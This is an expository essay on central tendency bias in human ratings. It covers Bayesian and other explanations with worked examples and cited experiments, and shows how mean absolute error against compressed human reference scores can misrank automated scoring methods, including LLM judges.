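A reader who reports the mean gives scores that are less spread out than the latent positions whenever the reader's beliefs are calibrated but uncertain. To prove this, let X be everything the reader knows about an essay, and let R = E[T|X] be the mean of the reader's resulting belief about the essay's latent position T.

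1. Split the latent position into the report and an error: T = R + e.
2. For any given X, the errors average zero, because R is by definition the average of T given X.
3. The reader's knowledge fixes R, so the errors average zero at every value of R, and e is uncorrelated with R.
4. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, so Var(T) = Var(R) + Var(e).
5. Var(e) is the average variance of the reader's beliefs, E[Var(T|X)].

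Rearranging gives:

Var(E[T|X]) = Var(T) − E[Var(T|X)]

The variance of the reports is the variance of the latent positions minus the average variance of the reader's beliefs about them. In the example, the latent positions have a variance of 5.10 and each belief has a variance of 2.28, which leaves 2.82 for the reports, or a standard deviation of 1.68, as in the table. The reports would have the full spread if the reader knew every essay's position exactly, and a reader who knew nothing about individual essays would score them all at the overall average.

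The identity also gives the compression factor k, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the reports from the latent positions. That slope is Var(R) divided by Var(T), or 0.55 here, so k is the share of the variation in quality that such a reader can detect.

This guarantee does not hold for the median or the mode. In this example, the median compresses the scores (standard deviation 2.00) and the mode stretches them (3.00). The identity also fails for overconfident readers, whose beliefs are narrower than their knowledge justifies. Their averages may well be more spread out than the true scores.

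### Is it a bias?

If a reader reports the mean, anyone who takes the scores at face value will be right on average. For example, the 100 essays that this reader scored 5.68 have latent positions that average exactly 5.68. The scores can still look systematically wrong, because the essays that belong at 7 get only 5.52 on average.

The word "unbiased" therefore has two senses. Reports are unbiased given the truth if items that belong at 7 get an average report of 7. They are unbiased given the report if items scored 7 have a true average of 7. Reporting the mean of a calibrated belief is unbiased given the report. In the example, reporting the mode is nearly unbiased given the truth, since essays that belong at 7 get an average report of 6.71. However, the essays it scores 7 have a true average of only 5.68.

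If the reports for each latent position average to that position, then each report is the position plus an unrelated error, so the reports are more spread out than the positions. If instead the items that receive a given report have latent positions that average to that report, the reports are less spread out than the positions. A rater with imperfect knowledge therefore can't meet both conditions.

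Ma and colleagues illustrate the two senses by simulating a million stimuli whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8. Observers receive a noisy reading of each value, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4. One observer reports the reading, and another reports the mean of a calibrated belief, which here is 0.8 times the reading.

When the true value is 10, the raw readings average 10 and the belief means average 8. But when the reading is 10, the true values average 8, which is what the second observer reports. The second observer's average squared error is also smaller, at 12.8 against 16 for the raw readings. The variance identity holds here too, since the variance of the true values (64) minus that of the reports (51.2) is 12.8.

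Averaging improves the estimates of common, middling items at the expense of rare, extreme ones. The formulas in the textbook imply that the belief mean has a smaller expected squared error than the raw reading for true values within 12 of the centre, and a larger one beyond that. About 13% of the values lie that far out. For a true value of 20, the expected squared error is about 26 for the belief mean and 16 for the raw reading.

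Ma and colleagues conclude that a pull towards the mean can be a sign of an optimal strategy. They cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who complained that "bias" sounds reprehensible, though it is just one of two components of error, on an equal footing with variance. This seems right for a single observer who wants small squared errors. Such reports still count as central tendency bias, but the bias isn't evidence that the rater is careless or timid.

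The defence weakens when researchers use the ratings as reference scores, for two reasons. The first is that whether items given a certain score really average that score depends on the mix of items. In the 200 essays, 5.68 is the right score for the promising essays because 40% of them really belong at 7. If a researcher built a test set only from essays that belong at 7 or 1, nearly all the promising ones would be 7s, and a reader who had not been told about the selection would score them far too low.

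The other reason is that reference scores are usually averages over several raters. Suppose ten of Ma and colleagues' observers each receive an independent reading of a stimulus and report 0.8 times that reading. If their reports average 8, their readings average 10. The errors in the ten readings largely cancel, so the best estimate of the true value given all ten is about 9.8. Each observer's report is right on average when taken alone, but the panel's average is almost two points too close to the centre. Adding observers doesn't help, because they all multiply their readings by 0.8. A panel can therefore compress its scores even if every member behaves optimally, although the effect is smaller when members make the same mistakes, because averaging then removes less of the error.

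In the seven-essay example, the essays that the panel gave the same score do not average that score in latent position. The two it scored 3 have latent positions of 1 and 2, and the two it scored 5 have positions of 6 and 7. If the panel is typical, taking a score of 5 at face value would underrate an essay by a point and a half on average. Researchers can run this check wherever they know the items' true positions. If the items scored 5 average 5, the compression is no more than uncertainty requires. If they average 6.5, something besides uncertainty is also compressing the scores.

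Reporting the mean doesn't always pull estimates of every item inwards. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2021), in *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder*, analysed observers who perceive a magnitude through noisy signals in the brain and then report the mean of their belief about it. The resulting error combines a pull towards the most common values with a push towards the values that the brain registers less precisely. If the brain registers common values most precisely, the push is towards rare values and opposes the pull.

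In Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's model, the direction of the error depends on the task for which the brain has allocated its precision. The error points towards common values if the task is to estimate magnitudes with a small squared error, and towards rare values if the task is to choose the larger of two magnitudes for a reward proportional to the one chosen. They cite an experiment by Brayanov and Smith in which people's judgments were biased towards common values when they estimated weights and towards rare values when they compared them.

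Their formula is an approximation for small amounts of noise and concerns physical magnitudes. The variance identity also limits outward bias. If an observer's beliefs are calibrated, the reports must still vary less overall than the true values, so outward bias on some items must be more than offset by inward bias on others.

### Do raters really average?

Douven's account requires people to have something like a belief distribution and to report a value near its mean. *Response processes for patients providing quantitative self-report data*, a qualitative study of how patients answered questions on a 1-to-7 scale, provides some direct evidence that people have several answers in mind. Patients often settled quickly on a region of two or three scores, then adjusted up or down within it or looked for a compromise. One patient, who had experienced both sides of the question in the past week,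 was "worried about moving too far in either direction" and so chose four.

Looking for a compromise between several candidate ratings is roughly like averaging them. However, the patient who answered 4 may not have been uncertain. They may have had a mixed week, in which case 4 was a fair description and was not pulled towards the middle. Another patient adjusted upwards and ended on 7. People don't calculate a mean, and what they do instead may differ from one question to the next.

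Assuming squared error raises the spacing problem, because squaring a distance makes sense only if the distances between the options are meaningful. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) found, using simulations and existing ratings, that averaging over many raters distorts the distances between items. The same applies to a rater's private average. Suppose the steps feel small to the reader near the ends of the scale and large near the middle, so that the seven options really sit at 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4, 5.5, 6.5 and 7. The belief with .40 on 7 then has a mean of 5.84, which is closest to the option labelled 5, so the reader ticks 5 instead of 6. The mode is still the option labelled 7, and the median the option labelled 6, under any spacing that keeps the order.

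Two people with identical beliefs and the same wish to avoid large errors could therefore give different answers because they perceive different gaps between the options. We don't know how common this is. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a study of what happens to survey findings when researchers respace the answer options, there is surprisingly little direct evidence on how respondents interpret the scales.

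Averaging works worst when a belief is split between two extremes. Suppose a reader thinks that an essay is equally likely to be a brilliant parody, worth a 7, or complete nonsense, worth a 1. With squared error, the best answer is the mean, 4, which has an expected penalty of 9, compared with 18 for either extreme. Yet the reader is sure that the essay isn't a 4, and a researcher who sees that rating can't tell this reader from one who is certain that the essay is mediocre. With absolute error, every answer from 1 to 7 has an expected penalty of 3. If the parody becomes even slightly more likely, the median and the mode both jump to 7, while the mean barely moves.

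Ma and colleagues mention that an observer might also sample from the belief distribution, giving each answer as often as its probability suggests. If 100 readers share the example belief and answer this way, about 40 tick 7, 25 tick 6 and so on. Their answers average 5.68, the mean of the belief, although no reader does any averaging. As with midpoint responders, only the individual ratings would distinguish this panel from one whose members all report the mean on a slider. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 in the sampling panel and 0 in the other. If the beliefs are calibrated, one sampler's scores for the 200 essays are spread out just like the latent positions, so an index based on a single rater's spread would not reveal a problem.

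Data from perception experiments often can't settle which summary people report. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, the beliefs are symmetrical bell curves, so the mean, median and mode are the same number, which lies nearer the centre than the truth. The pull there comes from the observer's prior expectations about which values are common, and the choice of loss function, which sets the penalty for errors, is irrelevant. Bayesian explanations of the central tendency combine prior expectations, evidence and a loss function, and Mamassian points out that more than one combination can explain the pull. Squared error is one of several candidate loss functions.

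People sometimes favour the middle for reasons other than averaging. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that people's reported beliefs in an economic experiment were biased towards the mean of the distribution, which is what averaging would produce. But they also describe hide-and-seek games in which hiders favour the middle positions, even though seekers can exploit the habit. Averaging can't explain this, because the hiders have no uncertain quantity to summarise. If the same habit affects questionnaires, some of the bunching that looks like averaging comes from a preference for the middle.

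The most direct test is to ask people for both their probabilities and a single rating, then see which summary the rating matches. The test needs items people have lopsided beliefs about, because otherwise the mean, median and mode coincide. Whole-number ratings can't always separate the three. In the example, a 7 would point to the mode, but a 6 would fit the mean, the median, or a cautious person who started from the mode and went down by one. A slider would help to separate the mean, 5.68, from 6, if people could state their probabilities that precisely. Asking for the probabilities first might also prompt people to average them when they otherwise wouldn't. This problem doesn't arise with computer programs that output a probability for every option.

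## Other explanations: prior expectations, caution and incentives

Douven's account concerns how raters turn an uncertain belief into a rating. But raters usually have some expectation of what they are about to rate, and this may shift the belief itself towards the middle. Even a rater who reports the most probable value will then compress the scores. For example, a teacher whose students nearly always write essays worth a 4 will need strong evidence to believe that the next one is a 7.

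### Combining an impression with an expectation

Suppose a reader's impression of an essay, x, is the essay's latent position plus a normally distributed random error with variance σ². Suppose also that, before reading, the reader expects essays' positions to be normally distributed with mean m and variance τ².

After reading, the probability of each possible position t is proportional to the product of two things: how likely the impression x would be if the essay belonged at t, and how common the reader thinks such essays are. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

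log P(t | x) = constant − (x − t)²/(2σ²) − (t − m)²/(2τ²)

This is a quadratic in t, so the belief is another bell curve. Its peak is where the slope is zero:

(x − t)/σ² = (t − m)/τ²

Solving for t gives the reader's estimate:

estimate = wx + (1 − w)m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This estimate is the mean, median and mode of the belief, so the reader's report lies closer to m than the impression does, whichever of the three they give.

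If many such readers judge an essay that belongs at t, their impressions average t and their estimates average m + w(t − m), so the compression factor k equals w. Ma and colleagues' simulated observers multiplied each reading by 0.8, so their w was 0.8.

The table shows what happens to an essay that belongs at 7 if the reader expects essays to average 4 with a variance of 4, the variance of the seven example essays.

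| Variance of the reader's errors (σ²) | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression factor (k = w) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average estimate for the essay | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation of repeated estimates | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The last row, wσ, rises and then falls as the errors grow. A reader with almost no idea how good the essay is rarely moves far from 4. That reader's answers are as consistent as those of a reader who judges the essay well, so consistency is a poor sign of knowledge.

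We can also use the formula to check whether expectations could explain a particular amount of compression. The panel that rated the seven essays had a k of about 1/3. If its readers had accurate expectations, their errors would need a variance of 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Such a reader would judge an essay that belongs at 4 to be a 7 or better, or a 1 or worse, nearly 30% of the time, which is hard to believe of a competent reader. But a reader who wrongly expects most essays to fall between 3 and 5 (τ² = 1) would reach the same k with an error standard deviation of only 1.4 points. So either poor judgment or narrow expectations could be responsible, and we can't determine which from the ratings alone.

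### Category adjustment and the role of confidence

Psychologists had proposed much the same formula for memory. According to the category adjustment model, as Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea (2000) present it in *Why do categories affect stimulus judgment?*, people remember a thing inexactly and combine the memory with what they know about its category, because this makes their estimates more accurate on average. Participants in that paper's experiments judged the fatness of computer-drawn fish, the greyness of squares and the lengths of lines. Duffy, Huttenlocher and Crawford (2006) later tested the model on children in *Children use categories to maximize accuracy in estimation*.

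According to the model, when the items in a category are closely bunched, people should rely on the category more, and their estimates of any one item should vary less. A simple fear of extremes wouldn't obviously have this effect. In the formula, a smaller τ lowers w and therefore wσ.

Huttenlocher and colleagues compared how much people's errors on similar lines varied in bunched and spread-out sets. The errors varied less in the bunched set in two of the three comparisons. For long lines, the standard deviation was 52 pixels when people saw only long lines and 78 when they also saw short ones. For short lines there was no difference. Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated the experiment with 41 people and also found the effect in two of three comparisons, but this time it appeared for short lines (21 against 31 pixels) and not for long ones. The prediction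 seems to hold more often than not, but it isn't clear when.

Central tendency bias probably arises late in the rating process. Aston, Negen and colleagues (2021), in *Central tendency biases must be accounted for*, cite evidence that it arises when people reconstruct what they saw, not when they first perceive it. If so, a rater may form a fairly accurate impression of an essay and still report a score that is too close to the middle.

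The most direct test of the formula is to change the amount of noise and see whether the compression changes with it. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021) asked 300 people recruited online to estimate the number of dots on a screen. Each person saw 240 arrays in six blocks. Before each block, the experimenters announced its average number of dots, which was between 30 and 50. The arrays ranged up to 15 dots either side of that average. Half stayed on the screen for two seconds and half for a tenth of a second. After each estimate, people rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

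The estimates were compressed, and people gave higher estimates for the same number of dots in blocks with a higher average. Both effects were weaker when people were more confident, and the estimates followed the true number more closely, by 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Confident answers might differ from hesitant ones in other ways, but the experimenters chose the viewing times at random, and longer viewing also made people more confident, more responsive to the true number and less reliant on the block's average. More noise therefore causes more compression, at least for dots. The variation in people's answers also rose and then fell with confidence, as in the last row of the table.

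Xiang and colleagues then reanalysed six older experiments. In all six, estimates followed the truth more closely when people were confident, but confident people relied significantly less on the average in only one. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the averages in those experiments varied too little to show the effect.

People could earn a dollar if one randomly chosen estimate was within two dots of the true number. This rule favors reporting the most probable value over the mean, but the estimates were still compressed. The formula for the normal case predicts this because the mean and the most probable value of a normal distribution are the same.

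### Expectations or the last few items?

Duffy, who co-wrote the study of children, later criticized the category adjustment model. Duffy and Smith object that people may instead lean towards the last few things they saw. The two explanations are hard to separate because a line that is longer than average is usually also longer than the line before it. When researchers average over many trials, a pull towards the previous line therefore looks like a pull towards the average.

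Duffy and Smith predicted each of the 7,751 answers in their replication from the length of the line, the running mean of all earlier lines, and the lines seen most recently. When they left out the recent lines, the answer rose by 0.087 pixels for each extra pixel in the running mean, a statistically significant effect. When they included the previous line, this figure fell to 0.038, with a standard error of 0.037, while the previous line had a small but clear effect of 0.034.

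They concluded that people lean towards recent lines and not towards the average. The second claim is less certain than the first. A running mean hardly changes after the first few dozen lines, so the data contain little information about its effect, and an estimate of 0.038 with that standard error is compatible with both zero and 0.1.

Crawford (2019), in *Reply to Duffy and Smith's (2018) reexamination*, made a similar point about a 2010 experiment that Duffy and Smith had also reanalysed. One group first saw lines that averaged 180 pixels and then lines that averaged 268, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The two groups' answers leaned towards different lengths in the first half and converged in the second. A pull towards the average of everything seen so far would produce this pattern, whereas a pull towards recent lines would have kept the groups apart. Crawford then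 predicted people's errors from each line's distance to the running mean and to the mean of the last three lines. The weights were 0.113 and 0.085, so both seemed to matter, and the running mean mattered slightly more.

In *Omitted-variable bias and other matters*, Duffy and Smith (2019) replied that Crawford had left the length of the line itself out of the regression. When they included it, the weight on the running mean fell to 0.040 (standard error 0.028), and the analysis became identical to their own.

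They are right about the algebra, but their corrected regression still leaves part of the pull unexplained:

answer = 13.0 + 0.803 × line + 0.040 × running mean + 0.092 × mean of last three

If people leaned only towards the running mean and recent lines, the three weights would add up to 1 and there would be no constant. The weights add up to 0.935. The missing 0.065 and the constant of 13.0 together equal a pull towards a fixed length of 13.0/0.065, or 200 pixels. The same calculation for a second experiment from 2010 gives about 224 pixels. Lines in both experiments ranged from 80 to 368 pixels, with a midpoint of 224. These estimates are rough because the constants have large standard errors, but they suggest that people also leaned towards a stable idea of a medium-length line. Recent lines account for about half of the compression in the first experiment and a third in the second.

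Saarela, Niemi and Olkkonen (2023), in *Independent short- and long-term dependencies in perception*, asked 12 people to compare colours and another 12 to compare line lengths. When they analysed the average and the recent items together, each had its own effect. People whose judgments were noisier also showed more bias.

In a more recent experiment, Niemi, Saarela and Olkkonen (2026), in *Serial dependence does not build up to central tendency bias*, asked 24 people to reproduce the tilt of striped patches. Tilt is circular, so the full range of tilts has no middle, but a 70-degree range does. People's answers shifted towards the previous tilt with both ranges, but with the 70-degree range they also shifted slightly away from the middle. A pull towards recent items is therefore not enough to produce central tendency bias, although this result may apply only to tilt.

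*A unitary mechanism underlies adaptation to both local and global environmental statistics*, a study of how people judge time intervals, attributes both effects to a single mechanism. This is plausible, because people who assume that the world is stable should average everything they have seen, while people who assume that it keeps changing should give recent items more weight. Both would be using expectations and would differ only in how quickly they revise them.

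The dispute matters less for anyone who uses a panel's average ratings. If each rater reads the essays in a different random order, the essays that come before any given one will average out across raters to about the average of the set. A panel whose members all lean 20% of the way towards the previous essay will then have a k of about 0.8 around that average. If everyone reads the essays in the same order, the scores will also depend on that order, so an essay that follows a brilliant one will score too high.

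### A case with too little noise

People sometimes compress their answers far more than their uncertainty could justify. Alexi, Cleary and colleagues (2018), in *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation*, showed 103 young women pictures of female bodies in seven size categories, from very thin to very overweight. The women marked each body's size on a line with pictures of extreme sizes at its ends. k was about 0.68, meaning that their placements rose by only that fraction of a category for each one-category increase in the size shown.

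The same woman's placements of the same category varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.35 categories. Alexi and colleagues calculated that an ideal observer with so little noise would compress the differences between bodies by about 2%, but these women compressed them by 32%. Their placements also shifted towards the previous body, but this would account for less than 2% more.

Compressing answers also reduces their scatter, so consistency can exaggerate precision. Aston and colleagues show how to correct for this by dividing the standard deviation by the slope. Here that gives 0.35/0.68, or 0.51 categories, and the normal-case formula then implies a loss of about 6%, still far below 32%.

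The women whose placements were less precise also didn't compress more, though they should have if expectations were responsible. Alexi and colleagues suggest that people may avoid using the whole line. The researchers didn't know the actual weights of the women in the pictures, so the true positions are uncertain, but they cite an earlier study with known weights that found a slope of 0.72.

### Expectations that are too narrow

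Expectations can be wrong even when people have just been told the facts. In earlier experiments, people learned a distribution from examples, but the 379 people in the auction experiment by Crosetto and colleagues were told what it was. They bid against a computer whose bid was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100 (1 to 60 in some versions). They then divided 100 percentage points among five equal ranges to show where they thought the computer's bid would fall. The correct answer was 20 for each range, and a good answer could earn up to €4.

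| Range of the computer's bid | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average reported probability | 14.3% | 23.0% | 27.7% | 21.3% | 13.7% |

About 73% of people gave something other than equal probabilities, and just over half gave answers that peaked away from the two ends.

Misunderstanding may explain a little of the effect, but not most of it. Participants had to calculate the probabilities of several ranges, such as 39 to 72, and couldn't continue until every answer was correct. Many made mistakes at first, often by miscounting the ends of a range, so Crosetto and colleagues compared people who got all of these right at the first attempt with those who didn't. Peaked answers were about as common in both groups, at 53% and 55%. People who failed the easiest question, about the range from 1 to 10,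 gave peaked answers somewhat more often than those who passed it (61% against 52%), but the difference could easily be chance.

Crosetto and colleagues also checked whether the payments could have encouraged peaked answers:

- The scoring rule gives cautious people a reason to report flatter probabilities than they believe. That would make peaks smaller.
- People might have used their reports as insurance against losing the auction, by putting more probability on bids higher than their own. Only 9 of the 379 answers fitted that pattern exactly, and 13 did with some allowance for rounding.
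- Five ranges have an obvious middle one. But a similar experiment with 20 ranges, by other researchers, also found a peak near the middle.

About 65% of people gave probabilities consistent with their separate estimate of the chance of winning, and people who thought high bids were likely tended to bid higher themselves. This suggests that they weren't answering at random and believed what they reported, though they bid first and may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit their bids.

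Crosetto and colleagues don't know what causes the effect. They speculate that people are used to quantities that cluster around a middle value, because equal probabilities are rare outside games and lotteries. If raters also expect too much clustering, they will compress their ratings more than they would with accurate expectations. With the ranges numbered from 1 to 5, the average reported distribution has a variance of 1.56, while the correct one has a variance of 2. When a rater's errors also have a variance of 2, the ratings should keep half of an item's distance from the centre if the rater's expectations are accurate, but only 44% if they are as narrow as the reported distribution.

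### Saving effort and avoiding trouble

The explanations so far assume that raters are trying to be accurate, but raters may also want to finish quickly. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. A respondent on the fortieth question of a survey may tick "neither agree nor disagree" because it is never badly wrong and needs no thought.

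Satisficing, or settling for the quickest acceptable answer, should be more common when questions are hard and when people are tired or indifferent. It doesn't always favour the middle, since that answer might be "agree" or the same answer as last time. It also differs from a pull toward the middle caused by noise, because the ratings of someone who has stopped reading contain no information about the items. If someone stops reading for only some questions, the result is the same as midpoint responding.

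Some raters may be sure of their opinion and still give a milder score, because extreme scores attract attention. An examiner who gives a 1 may have to defend it to a colleague who marked the same essay. A small extension of the normal-case formula shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two examiners have independent impressions, and each wants a score close to both the truth and the other's score. Let a be the weight on the truth and 1 − a the weight on agreement, with squared penalties for both.

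1. If the colleague's scores keep a share c of each impression's distance from m, a reader with impression x expects the colleague's score to be m + cw(x − m).
2. The reader's best score is then m + (aw + (1 − a)cw)(x − m).
3. If both readers behave in the same way, c must equal aw + (1 − a)cw, which gives c = aw/(1 − (1 − a)w).

With w = 0.8, readers who care only about the truth keep 0.8 of the distance. They keep 0.67 if they care equally about truth and agreement, and 0.5 if truth gets a quarter of the weight. If they care only about agreement, c is zero and both readers give every essay the same score. Exam boards that judge their raters mainly by how well they agree could therefore be encouraging central tendency bias. To test this, one could tell some raters but not others that a colleague will see their scores.

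The middle option may also attract people simply because it is in the middle, as it did the hiders in hide-and-seek games. Crosetto and colleagues cite a similar habit in a game where players divide their troops among a row of battlefields and put too many in the central ones. On a rating form, people may read the middle option as the place for a typical item, which is often reasonable. But a reader who takes 4 to mean "typical of this pile" gives a typical essay a 4 whether the pile is good or bad. The scores may still be well spread out within the pile, but their average can't show how good the pile is.

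### Ratings at work

Managers have a reason to avoid low scores in performance reviews, because the scores can affect employees' pay. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, an IZA discussion paper, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) collected published rating distributions from firms with five-point scales. Managers hardly ever used the lowest two levels. Most employees got the middle level or the one above it, in proportions that varied by firm.

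These distributions are weak evidence of bias. The middle label on such scales is often "meets expectations", and most employees may well meet them. Rilke and Sliwka point out that there is no objective definition of when someone's performance is "exceptional" or "needs improvement". Firms also tend to dismiss very poor performers and try not to hire them, which would leave the lower levels nearly empty even if every manager rated accurately.

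To compare human raters with an optimal one, Rilke and Sliwka used data from an experiment that Kusterer and Sliwka had run in 2024. Online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images, ten images on each of ten pages. Each supervisor saw a worker's result on one random page, together with the distribution of all workers' results, which averaged 42.5% correct. The supervisor then rated the worker from 0 to 100, with instructions that the rating should reflect the percentage correct over all ten pages. Because workers' true performance was known, Rilke and Sliwka could estimate the best possible guess by fitting a line that predicts true performance from the result on one page.

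When the rating had no consequences for the worker, the supervisors' ratings followed this line:

rating = 17.0 + 0.603 × result on the page

If one worker did 10 points better than another on the page, the supervisors' ratings differed by about 6 points on average. This compression is close to what an optimal rater would do, because one page is a noisy sample of the ten. The machine ratings in the same paper matched the optimal line almost exactly and had a slope of 0.525, so if anything the supervisors compressed slightly too little.

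The supervisors' ratings moved towards 42.8, the point where the line gives a rating equal to the page result (17.0/(1 − 0.603)). This is almost exactly the workers' average of 42.5 and well below the scale's midpoint of 50. In this experiment, then, the supervisors moved their ratings towards what they expected of a worker and not towards the midpoint.

This describes the average supervisor, but different supervisors gave very different ratings to workers with the same page result. An optimal rater's score would depend only on that result. In the human ratings, the result and whether the rating decided the worker's bonus together explained just 27% of the variation. Averaging over many supervisors would hide these differences.

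Other supervisors knew that the worker would receive a bonus of up to $2 in proportion to the rating, and they gave ratings about 10 points higher for the same page result. The slope was 0.07 lower, but with a standard error of 0.13 it may not have changed. Kindness seems to have raised ratings without making the supervisors distinguish less between workers.

On a five-point scale, the same kindness would give good and excellent employees the same top rating, just as severity gives the weakest essays the same bottom rating. Real managers also know the people they rate, and they rarely have a histogram of everyone's results or an exact count of what someone got right. Economic models of appraisal therefore treat a rating as a compromise between accuracy and the manager's feelings about the employee.

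Having raters assess several people together may help. Rilke and Sliwka cite several psychological studies in which raters who did this gave more varied and more accurate ratings than raters who assessed people one at a time. Comparing people directly probably gives a rater more information than memory does, and it makes identical scores harder to justify.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what would change the ratings. "Avoiding extremes" in the table covers both the wish not to stand out and the fear of having to justify a score.

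| Change | Prior expectations | Saving effort | Avoiding extremes | Middle option seen as typical | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters become surer | Weaker pull | Little change, unless the task also becomes easier | Weaker pull if sure raters are readier to defend a score | No change | Weaker pull, also when experimenters reduced the noise themselves (Xiang and colleagues). Among the judges of body size, precision made no difference (Alexi and colleagues) |
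| The items come from a higher range | The centre moves up, so the same item scores higher | The centre stays at the easiest option | The centre stays at the midpoint | The same item scores lower, because it is now less than typical | The centre moved with the items when Hollingworth's observers reproduced arm movements. In the typing task it was at the workers' average and not the midpoint (Rilke and Sliwka) |
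| The scale has different labels | No change if raters understand the new labels | The pull follows whichever option looks safe | Weaker pull if the end labels are milder | Weaker pull if the middle label no longer suggests "ordinary" | Little direct evidence for people, as Rilke and Sliwka varied the labels only for machine ratings |
| Raters earn money for accuracy | The pull remains, but weakens if raters take more care | Weaker pull | Weaker pull if the money outweighs the awkwardness | Little change | Reported beliefs peaked in the middle despite payment, but there was no unpaid group for comparison (Crosetto and colleagues) |
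| The person rated earns money from a high rating | No change | No change | Low scores become rarer | No change | Ratings rose by about 10 points out of 100, with no clear change in compression (Rilke and Sliwka) |

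## Why mean absolute difference from human scores can rank methods wrongly

Compression in human ratings matters most when researchers use those ratings to judge something else. The usual yardstick is the mean absolute error, or MAE. For each item, the researcher takes the gap between the method's score s and the reference score h, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps over all n items:

MAE = (|s₁ − h₁| + … + |sₙ − hₙ|) / n

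An MAE of 0.5 means that a method's scores differ from the human scores by half a point on average. Two methods score the seven essays, with the panel's ratings as the reference. The first gives each essay's exact latent position, and the second gives every essay a 4.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | |
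| Exact method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Its gap from the panel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8/7 = 1.14 |
| Constant method | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Its gap from the panel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The method that assigns scores without using the essays has half the error of the method that scores every essay correctly, when error is the mean absolute difference from the panel's scores. However, only the correct method's scores correlate with the panel's.

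### When a constant answer wins

The same thing can happen with any number of items. Suppose latent positions t are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, and every human score is h = m + k(t − m).

1. The exact method reports t, so its gap from the human score is (1 − k)(t − m).
2. The constant method reports m, so the size of its gap is k|t − m|.
3. The average size of t − m is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. This is a standard result for a normal quantity centred on zero, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmark tests, uses it to work out an expected MAE from a standard deviation.

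The exact method's MAE is therefore (1 − k)σ√(2/π) and the constant method's is kσ√(2/π), so the constant method has the lower MAE whenever k is below one half. Random errors in the human scores raise both MAEs but do not change this threshold.

Where experimenters knew the true values, k was usually above one half, at about 0.77 for Hollingworth's lines, 0.68 for judgments of body size and 0.60 for supervisors who rated typists. At those values, an exact method would be closer to the human scores than a constant would, but no real method is exact. If a method doesn't compress its scores but makes random errors with standard deviation g, the constant is closer when g² is larger than (2k − 1)σ². With k = 0.6 and σ = 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.7 points is enough. Such a method would still correlate at about 0.9 with the latent positions, which is excellent by the standards of essay marking.

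An MAE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the human scores vary. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people and language models rated the reasoning behind 170 forecasts on a five-level rubric. The average gaps between human and model ratings were 0.37 to 0.44, which the paper describes as strikingly low. If the human ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5, a rater who always gave the average human score would have an MAE of about 0.40, similar to the models'. If the standard deviation were 1, the same strategy would give an MAE of about 0.80, and the models' results would be impressive.

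Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. One measure in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) is the number of language-model set-ups whose MAE against human annotators is above 0.5 on a 1-to-7 scale. With σ = 1.5, an exact method would exceed that limit if k were below 0.58, and a constant would stay within it if k were below 0.42. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) divides the gap by the length of the scale and counts anything up to 10% as good alignment. For the seven essays, the average gap is 9.5% for the constant method and 19% for the exact method. The paper does point out that this measure can stay small when a program misses the differences between items, and it also reports an agreement measure that takes those differences into account.

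A constant answer can have an MAE close to that of a method that orders items moderately well. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) describes a program that predicted experts' ratings of 195 practice conversations, in which students counselled simulated patients or parents. Its MAE was 0.70 on a five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.82 from always answering the experts' average. Yet the program put the conversations in a moderately good order, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Its scores were just very bunched, averaging 3.28 for conversations that the experts rated 2 and 3.94 for those they rated 5.

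Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a related problem in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which uses 951 critiques of philosophical and political arguments that experts rated from 0 to 1. They warn that on some measures a language model's result depends heavily on how its scores are calibrated, so the scores may need to be recalibrated first. In peer review, human scores often cluster at 5 or 6, and *Beyond Rating* (2026) warns that a program can match such scores through simple prompting without writing a useful review.

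One remedy is to calculate the MAE separately for low, middling and high items. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) does this for programs that predict people's questionnaire scores, because a program that stays near the average can have a competitive overall MAE while it underestimates the extremes. The method uses three bands of the human scores: the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter. This exposes a program that compresses more than people do, but it can't reveal compression in the human scores themselves. For the seven essays, the constant method wins in every band:

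| Essays | A and B | C, D and E | F and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE of the exact method | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| MAE of the constant method | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### A noisy method that shares the compression

Researchers would probably notice if a program gave every essay a 4. A more worrying alternative to the exact method is one that can distinguish between essays, though less well, and compresses its scores as much as people do.

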